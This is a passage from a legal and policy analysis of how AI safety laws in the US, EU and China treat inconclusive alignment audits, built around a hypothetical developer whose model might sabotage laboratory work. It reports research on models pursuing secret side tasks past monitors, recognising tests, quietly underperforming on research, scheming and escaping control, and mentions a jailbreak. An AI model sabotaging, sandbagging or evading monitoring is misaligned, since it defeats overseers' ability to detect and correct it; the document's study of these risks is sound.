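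California considered a similar duty. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but according to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, the requirement was removed to meet opponents' concerns. The state returned to the subject in 2026 with separate audit laws.

### Was a statement materially false or misleading?

All three acts forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The acts make an exception if the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds at the time.

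Here the wording of a finding can decide the case. "Our monitoring found no sabotage" is literally true if the monitoring was done and found none, even if the model sabotages something a month later. "Our model does not commit sabotage" claims more than any audit could support. A developer therefore has a strong legal reason to hedge, but the hedge protects it less if it knew that its monitoring could not have caught sabotage and left that out.

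The attorney general would normally have to prove that the statement was false or misleading and that the error was material. None of the acts assigns the burden of proving good faith. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception, so Harrow might have to show what its staff knew when they wrote the card and why the wording seemed reasonable. Internal drafts and test records would then be important evidence and could help either side.

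The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and its management. If Harrow falsely advertised that its model never invents a measurement, these acts probably would not cover the claim, but ordinary consumer or contract law might.

### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. According to Kodama and Chen, a company has these duties if it used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants it a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 of the act, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a developer to evaluate its models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

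The article does not say how far a developer has to reduce a risk. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how to comply, addresses this in its fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Signatories must specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model.

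The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) breaks the decision into steps:

1. The developer writes its acceptance criteria into its safety framework. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may also take account of what the model tends to do.
2. It gathers evidence about the particular model, including test results.
3. It compares the evidence with the criteria and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, for later improvements to the model and for safeguards that people might get around.
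4. It determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. If so, it may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four named risks, including loss of control. Alignment findings are therefore directly relevant to the decision, without any need to show that a single incident might hurt more than 50 people.

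Under the Code, a developer accounts for hedged findings through the safety margin. Suppose Harrow's auditors saw no sabotage, but the model seemed to recognise a third of the jobs as tests. Harrow could not simply enter "none found". It would have to allow for the possibility that the tests had missed something. But the Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so two developers could apply different margins to the same audit and reach opposite decisions, and each could plausibly claim to have followed the Code.

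The Code also sets expectations for the evidence, which the American states largely leave to the developer. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should, where appropriate, have, including access to the model's internal activity and to versions with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. An outside review limited to the developer's own report, like METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, would probably not be enough by itself.

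A developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. One way to do this, according to guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, is to compare its measures with those in an approved code and explain any gaps. Under the same guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This is the clearest case in these laws of a developer having to show that its approach to safety is good enough.

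Signatories have an easier task because the Code supplies the method, but they must still justify their criteria. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the state penalties for any single violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its powers to enforce these duties date from August 2026.

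### The release test that California and New York dropped

Legislators in both states first tried to make safety itself the legal question. The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The first version of New York's RAISE Act similarly prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage.

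Under either rule, Harrow's audit could have been central to the case if the sabotage could have caused harm on that scale. Because "unreasonable" is narrower than "any", a court would probably have weighed the likelihood and severity of the harm and the precautions available. The clean result would have helped Harrow, but the government would have pointed to the jobs that the model recognised as tests and to the kinds of laboratory work that nobody tried.

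Under these rules, an attorney general suing over a release would ordinarily have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so Harrow would not necessarily have had to prove that its model was safe.

New York moved towards California's later approach. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the governor and legislative leaders based the act on SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended text requires a framework that covers how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". It does not ban unreasonably risky releases. Harrow would have to describe and follow a process for deciding whether to deploy, but it would make the decision itself.

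Part of the older standard remains in the opening findings of both acts, where legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This might influence how a judge reads an unclear provision, but the penalty clauses do not mention a failure to take due care.

### Did the model reach a set score?

Unlike the American and European laws, China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), sets a numerical limit on failures. It has been in force since November 1, 2025. China classes it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

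The standard's assessment methods set these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | The model refuses at least 95% |
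| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | The model refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Assessors draw the questions about the 31 risks at random from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider must update at least once a month. The checks on refusals guard against a model that passes by refusing everything.

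The 31 risks all concern content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven infringe other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

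The standard includes no alignment property among its requirements, and it sets no score for sabotage, resistance to control or deception of the developer. The rule against inaccurate content concerns whether an answer is wrong, and a model can give correct answers while hiding its aims from its developer.

The closest it comes is a duty to inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. It sets no pass rate for these inspections. The assessor checks that the provider has a way of detecting and handling backdoors and has kept records of using it. A record of an inspection that found no backdoors would satisfy the assessor, even though it wouldn't show how likely the method was to find one.

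A fixed score makes the verdict easy to state, but the verdict doesn't show how close the result was or how the model did on each risk. In a sample of 1,000, a model passes with 100 unacceptable answers and fails with 101. The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on a given kind of discrimination, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail every one of those and still score about 97.5% if it answered everything else acceptably.

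### The laws compared

The table shows how each law would treat an audit that reported no evidence of dangerous behaviour. Where an act does not say who must prove what, the table assumes the ordinary rules for civil cases.

| Law | Question | Who must prove what | Effect of a "no evidence found" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | Did the developer publish and report what it had to? | The attorney general proves that something was missing or deficient | Publishing it helps meet the duty, as publishing a bad or inconclusive result would |
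| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | Did a large developer follow its own framework? | The attorney general proves a breach | Helps if the framework promised that test or made release depend on its result |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | Was a statement about catastrophic risk materially false or misleading? | The attorney general proves that it was; the developer may have to prove good faith and reasonableness | Supports a carefully worded statement, unless the developer left out a known weakness in the search |
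| Illinois act, from 2028 | Did the developer substantially comply? | The developer opens its records and an independent auditor reports | Shows that the developer ran a test, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe |
| EU AI Act, developer that signed the Code | Is the remaining systemic risk acceptable? | The developer justifies its criteria and decision; the Commission must find an intentional or negligent breach before fining it | Counts towards acceptance, after a safety margin for what the tests may have missed |
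| EU AI Act, developer that did not sign | Are the developer's own measures adequate? | The developer demonstrates that they are; the same condition applies to fines | Helps only if the developer can also show that its methods were adequate |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Did the service meet the pass marks? | The provider's service and records must pass every required check | An alignment audit does not affect the scores; a record of backdoor checks helps meet a separate requirement |
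| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the first RAISE text (repealed) | Did release create an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | The attorney general would have had to prove that it did | Would have been direct evidence for the developer, open to attack for gaps in coverage |

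## The view that developers must prove safety

No AI law now in force requires a developer to persuade an official that its model is safe before selling it, but some researchers think the law should. Under such a rule, Harrow would have to show that its laboratory model is safe, and any doubt its auditors left unresolved would count against release.

Wasil and colleagues (2024) set out an early version of this view in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. Before developing or deploying a powerful model, a developer would have to show that it keeps risks below those levels. It would need positive ("affirmative") evidence that it understands the model and that its safeguards work; a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI systems escape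 human control, but don't say whether that means per year, per model or per company.

### Why put the burden on developers

Supporters often argue first that the developer knows more about the model than the regulator does. Harrow, for instance, trained the model and holds the records. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can identify adequate safety practices more efficiently than regulators, because they learn about new models earlier and some of what they know is hard to pass on even when the law requires it.

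This argument proves less than its supporters want, because it justifies only a burden of production.

Another argument for this view is that Harrow collects the revenue from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if the release is a mistake. And if doubt favours the developer, a company that tests less gives the government less evidence to use against it. Putting the burden of persuasion on Harrow removes that incentive to test less. Buhl and colleagues add that only a handful of well-funded companies build frontier models, so the cost of compliance seems bearable.

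A false pass may also be irreversible. A company that wrongly holds back a model can release it the next year, but it may be unable to recall a model that has copied itself to an outside server or whose files it has published for anyone to download. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10–25%. If the true figure is even a small fraction of that, a false pass could do far more harm than a false fail, and it makes sense to resolve doubt in favour of delay.

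Irreversibility is the strongest of the three arguments, but it covers the fewest cases. If Harrow's model ruins some experiments, Harrow can pay for them. Wasil and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to advanced systems that pose risks to society as a whole.

Supporters of this view also point to other dangerous industries. American reactor designers must show that the expected rate of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years. According to Buhl and colleagues, some regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a document called a safety case before they license a facility.

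### A safety case for the claim that a model will not sabotage its developer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

Anthropic has published something close to a worked example of how a developer might try to show that "this model will not sabotage its developer's work". Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argues for a conclusion claim by claim, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades each claim. In an earlier pilot report, from October 2025, Anthropic said it was describing the existing level of risk, not making a safety case.

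The developer first has to restate the objective, because no one could show that a model will *never* commit sabotage. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical limit, a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Anthropic instead described the risk in words. It defined sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, and argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible". METR objected that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted against it. A regulator would need to know that to recognise a failed case.

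Anthropic's argument rests on four general claims:

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained by current methods is relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous aims consistently | Sufficient | Yes |
| 2. The alignment audit found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the audit | Significant issues | Uncertain |
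| 4. Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes serious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Yes |

METR could easily accept the second claim, that the auditors found no such aims, because it is only a report of the audit's result. Concluding that there are probably no such aims also requires the third claim, which METR did not find convincing.

Anthropic's evidence for the third claim is mixed. In one test, staff told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a similarly skilled model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. METR expects extra training would raise the score. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower,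 which made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. A second test examined whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it had failed to get the model to perform at its best.

Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor identified 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, but one of the three it missed was directly relevant here: quiet underperformance on research. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and cleared two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not trained the three models to conceal the sabotage.

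METR knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the audit had not caught. It thought there might be more, and that the model's ability to recognise tests could have weakened the results.

The scope sets out where the argument holds. Anthropic's scope covers sabotage by the model on its own initiative, mainly inside Anthropic, and leaves out people who deliberately use the model to cause harm. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale in a way that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage. Harrow would have to write a new case for medical laboratories because their staff, safeguards and data are different.

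Even with a clean audit and a well-defined scope, the case for safety rests on unproved assumptions, including that the model could not have fooled the auditors and that it behaves acceptably in situations they did not test. Anthropic says it knows of no way to rule out further misbehaviour in untested scenarios, and it acknowledges in its report that it may have missed rare forms.

A third assumption is that safeguards will catch what the audit missed, which is more plausible for some types of sabotage than for others. A model could, for example, do slightly bad work across a great deal of safety research. Anthropic rates the model's probable lack of any such tendency as a "strong" protection against this and its own monitoring as a "weak" one. For this type of sabotage, Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on the audit, even though the behaviour is easy to mistake for ordinary incompetence.

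The safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. That failure concerned misuse rather than sabotage, but a safety case claiming that those filters covered all traffic would have been wrong for eleven months.

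Engineers who specialise in safety cases object on more basic grounds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI safety cases tend to justify release by arguing that the developer looked for problems at the end and found none. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step in showing that they are safe. By that standard, Anthropic's first claim, about how it trains models, deserves more weight than it usually gets. To support it, Anthropic had another Claude model score each training environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power or influence over the wider world. None scored above 18, though METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments.

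Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. A regulator would therefore need enough expertise to reject a bad safety case.

### How three existing laws treat missing evidence

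Supporters often cite drug regulation as a model. European laws on chemicals and nature conservation also put a burden on the applicant, but they demand very different amounts of proof.

**Drug approval.** A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must refuse if the company has not done adequate safety tests, if the tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. It does not have to find that the drug is dangerous. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it does. In the statute, this standard applies to effectiveness, though people sometimes quote it as the safety standard.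 For safety, the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits.

An agency with the same powers could refuse Harrow's application for insufficient information because Harrow's audit has gaps. This can happen to an applicant even if its product is safe. Similarly, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's argument about automated research but didn't find the argument persuasive.

The comparison with drug approval fails on method. Drug companies and the FDA broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. Researchers often don't tell patients which treatment they are getting, because knowing can change the result, but alignment auditors cannot reliably keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. The FDA can approve some drugs early on less direct evidence, with conditions attached, but an ordinary application depends on trials that have no settled equivalent in AI.

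Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is titled "No data, no market". With some exemptions, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply a set of data. The company may not sell the substance without a registration.

The rule is less strict than the slogan suggests. When a company registers a substance, the agency checks that the file is complete, not that the data are good or show the substance to be safe. It can examine the file later and demand more. If authorities want to restrict a substance, they generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies need permission only for certain listed substances of very high concern. To get it, a company has to show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

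Under a rule like Article 5, Harrow could file its audit, hedges included, and start selling. The rule would keep the model off the market if a test were missing, but not if the result were inconclusive. It would therefore impose a burden of production but little burden of persuasion. That would still be better than letting developers choose not to test.

**The Waddenzee judgment.** The strictest of the three comes from a case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. Dutch authorities had licensed the fishing, and conservation groups challenged the licences. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that under the Habitats Directive, the EU's main law on protected natural sites, an authority may permit such an activity only if it has made certain that the activity will not harm the integrity of the site. That is the case where "no reasonable scientific doubt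 remains as to the absence of such effects".

Under this view, missing evidence leads to refusal, and so does real disagreement among experts. Harrow would almost certainly lose, and so would most frontier developers if the harm in question were sabotage. Apollo Research's statement that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence either way about its alignment would probably be enough to establish reasonable doubt.

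But the Court was protecting particular sites from particular projects, and ecologists could study the seabed and name the species at risk. The directive also lets a government approve a harmful project for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage. A legislature that copied the test for AI without this exception would create a much harsher rule than the directive's.

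### The objection that nobody can prove alignment

Some supporters have asked developers to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Critics answer that, taken literally, this would ban all advanced AI, since nobody knows what a proof of alignment would look like. They doubt officials would enforce such a ban. Officials might instead accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies can produce, or require proof of some narrow property that has little to do with alignment. The worry about narrow properties is realistic, since China's standard sets pass marks for the content of answers but none for sabotage.

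The usual reply is that a developer has to show that its model is *safe enough*. Nuclear regulators, for example, do not demand zero risk. Buhl and colleagues describe a common arrangement with three bands. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower limit requires no further action. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British practice means until the burden of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

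Feakins and colleagues apply the same thinking to AI. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. A developer could document the scheming that remains, explain why it could not reasonably be reduced further, and take responsibility for it.

This defeats the literal objection, since a rule that asks for "safe enough" is not a ban merely because certainty is out of reach. But such a rule works only if someone can tell whether a model meets the limit. A reactor designer can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and combine the figures. No one can do that for a model's hidden aims, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control would have the same effect as demanding proof. If a regulator instead used words such as "very low", the result would depend heavily on who was reading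 the case.

Developers of less capable models can make an easier case, which is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. It does not depend on what the model's aims are, and it probably makes the burden manageable for many systems.

Frontier developers are losing the ability to argue that their models are incapable of serious harm. METR's second major criticism of the Opus 4.6 report was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could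 not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Once it decided that the model had them, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious harm and had to rely on its safeguards and the model's behaviour, for which the evidence is weaker.

A strict rule at release would also make regulators decide without evidence from public use. METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence has limits, however. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that a known fault that has not yet caused a disaster may still cause one.

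A rule that applies only at release would also miss models that stay inside the company. Anthropic expects a substantial share of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from internal use, and it had no plans to release its Model 2. Wasil and colleagues would have the rule cover development as well as deployment. That would include internal models, but a developer would then have to make part of its case before training had finished, when there is no final model to audit. Drug law has a partial answer, since a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial.

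Buhl and colleagues accept much of what the critics predict. They write that we do not yet know how to assure the safety of systems with significant dangerous capabilities, and that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate safety case. Putting the burden on developers therefore amounts to a ban on deploying such systems until researchers learn how to assure their safety. People who think a false pass could be catastrophic can reasonably want such a ban, but they should say so openly, because "safe enough" suggests a test that a careful company could pass today.

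## The view that the government must prove danger

In most fields, a company can sell a new product without government approval, and officials who want to stop it need a reason that a court will accept. Some people want the law to treat AI models the same way. Harrow could then sell its laboratory model without removing the hedges from the audit, unless the government proved that the model was dangerous.

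The argument is based on liberty. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, uses "permissionless innovation" to mean that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Harrow broke no law by training a model. A ban would take the model away from laboratories that want it, and "we could not rule out sabotage" is a weak reason to do that.

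Supporters add that speculative risk has no natural limit. An auditor can always think of one more scenario, and Anthropic says it knows of no way to rule out misbehaviour in scenarios nobody has tried. Every honestly written system card will therefore contain some version of "cannot rule out", whether the model is safe or dangerous. A regulator who refuses permission because of that phrase would have to refuse every model. This is probably the best argument for this view, because it shows that the hedge alone does little to help a regulator decide which models to stop.

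Delay can also cause harm. Suppose Harrow's model reads tissue samples more accurately than the staff it assists. While it is off the market, some patients get wrong results, and nobody traces the errors to the regulator. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that most regulatory choices carry risks either way, so a rule against anything whose safety is in doubt would forbid many regulations too. He still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

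On this view, a developer may proceed when a finding is inconclusive. Apollo Research said its results on GPT-6 Astra gave no substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. Under the Waddenzee test, that finding would lead to a refusal, but on this view it means the government has not proved danger.

### Benzene and asbestos

American agencies have had to prove danger before. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm at much higher exposures but little at 10. It relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Since nobody had established a safe level for them, it assumed there was none and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

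The Supreme Court struck down the new limit five to four in 1980, in what lawyers call the Benzene decision. No opinion had a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk" to health.

He then limited this burden. OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or reach "anything approaching scientific certainty", and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. OSHA estimated the risk and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Supporters can say that the agency found the evidence and issued its rule,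 but the old limit stayed in force for another seven years.

In the Benzene decision, the agency had to prove a *risk*, which is easier than proving that harm will occur. Harrow's judge thought there was a 30% chance that the model tended towards sabotage, so she could not find that it probably did. But if the sabotage could kill people, she might well find that the model posed a significant risk, since 30% is far above one in a thousand.

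But her 30% would have to rest on evidence. "Nobody has ruled out sabotage" is the same kind of argument as "nobody has established a safe level of benzene", which Stevens rejected. The government's lawyer would need positive evidence of danger, such as sabotage by a closely related model. Harrow's model recognised a third of the jobs as tests, but that would not be enough, because it weakens the clean result without showing that the model is dangerous.

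The asbestos case was harder on the government. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), although it accepted that asbestos is a dangerous carcinogen. The statute required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the court found that the agency had not properly examined measures short of a ban. It also faulted the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitute products and for defending one part of the ban that would cost $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life.

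The EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the same section between that ruling and the statute's reform in 2016. Having to justify the remedy can evidently stop an agency even when it has proved the danger. A company can almost always propose a milder measure for an AI model, such as closer monitoring or a shorter list of customers. If Congress required the least burdensome measure, Harrow's lawyer could keep suggesting alternatives for years.

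### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In spring 2026 the White House briefly considered making developers prove that their models were safe. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April alarmed officials because the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order it issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access.

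That same month, the government restricted two models without publishing any proof. According to The Standing's critical account, *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on June 12. His letter suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer.

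The letter cited national security authorities and gave as its reason a belief that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. It gave no details of the method. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of it.

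The stated reasons did not include alignment findings. A jailbreak lets people misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model pursuing its own aims. The restriction by nationality also suggests that alignment was not the concern, since a model with dangerous aims would be no safer when Americans used it. Officials could have cited alignment evidence. Simula points out that the models' system card reported a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Because the letter is unpublished, outsiders cannot rule out an unstated reason.

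This is close to the worst case for people who think the state should justify its bans. An agency acted on a belief, withheld its evidence and caused two products to disappear overnight. It may have needed to act quickly if the jailbreak was as serious as officials thought, but no outsider could check whether it was. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

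### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two proposals would create such a process. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. The other is a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated on Capitol Hill and Politico published on October 16. Both put the burden of proof on the government, but they differ on who decides and how much evidence is enough.

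The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk is similar to California's. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending even if the catastrophe itself is not close. Harrow's lawyer would certainly argue for a narrower reading.

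The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A decision is due within 30 days.
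3. To continue, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office states that the secretary bears "the burden of justifying the order". That is accurate, but the burden is light. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase as the standard for temporarily suspending contractors, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The secretary may also appoint the person who runs the hearing. The court would then ask whether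 the secretary's reasoning was defensible, which is easier for the government than persuading a judge that the model is dangerous.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself before a model could be suspended, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency or official could suspend a model, and the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. Anthropic's June policy framework was looser and would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said that the draft represented the framework's proposals, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches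 Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The table compares the two proposals. "Presumably" marks the ordinary rule for civil cases.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm at risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the risk | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading the developer's control |
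| Who decides first | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence", if the developer asks for a hearing | Presumably "more likely than not" |
| Availability during the dispute | The order takes effect at once | Presumably stays available unless the judge grants a temporary order |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce |

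Harrow would probably keep its model on sale under either proposal, even if the sabotage could hurt more than 50 people, because the auditors saw no sabotage and the gaps in their work are not evidence of it. The proposals would differ if evidence emerged later. If a related model sabotaged a hospital laboratory, the secretary could stop Harrow's model that day under the FRONTIER Act and argue about it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to persuade a judge.

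Safety advocates criticized the draft on this point. Stanciuc cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the draft would make a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Less demanding checks matter more under a rule that puts the burden on the government, because evaluators would supply much of its evidence and weaker checks would give it less to bring to court.

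The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators to decide whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would report at least every six months and list any limits on what they could see. The developer would have to respond to a bad report, and future regulations might require corrective action, but only the secretary could order a suspension. If an evaluator could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate, the developer would be free to keep the model on the market.

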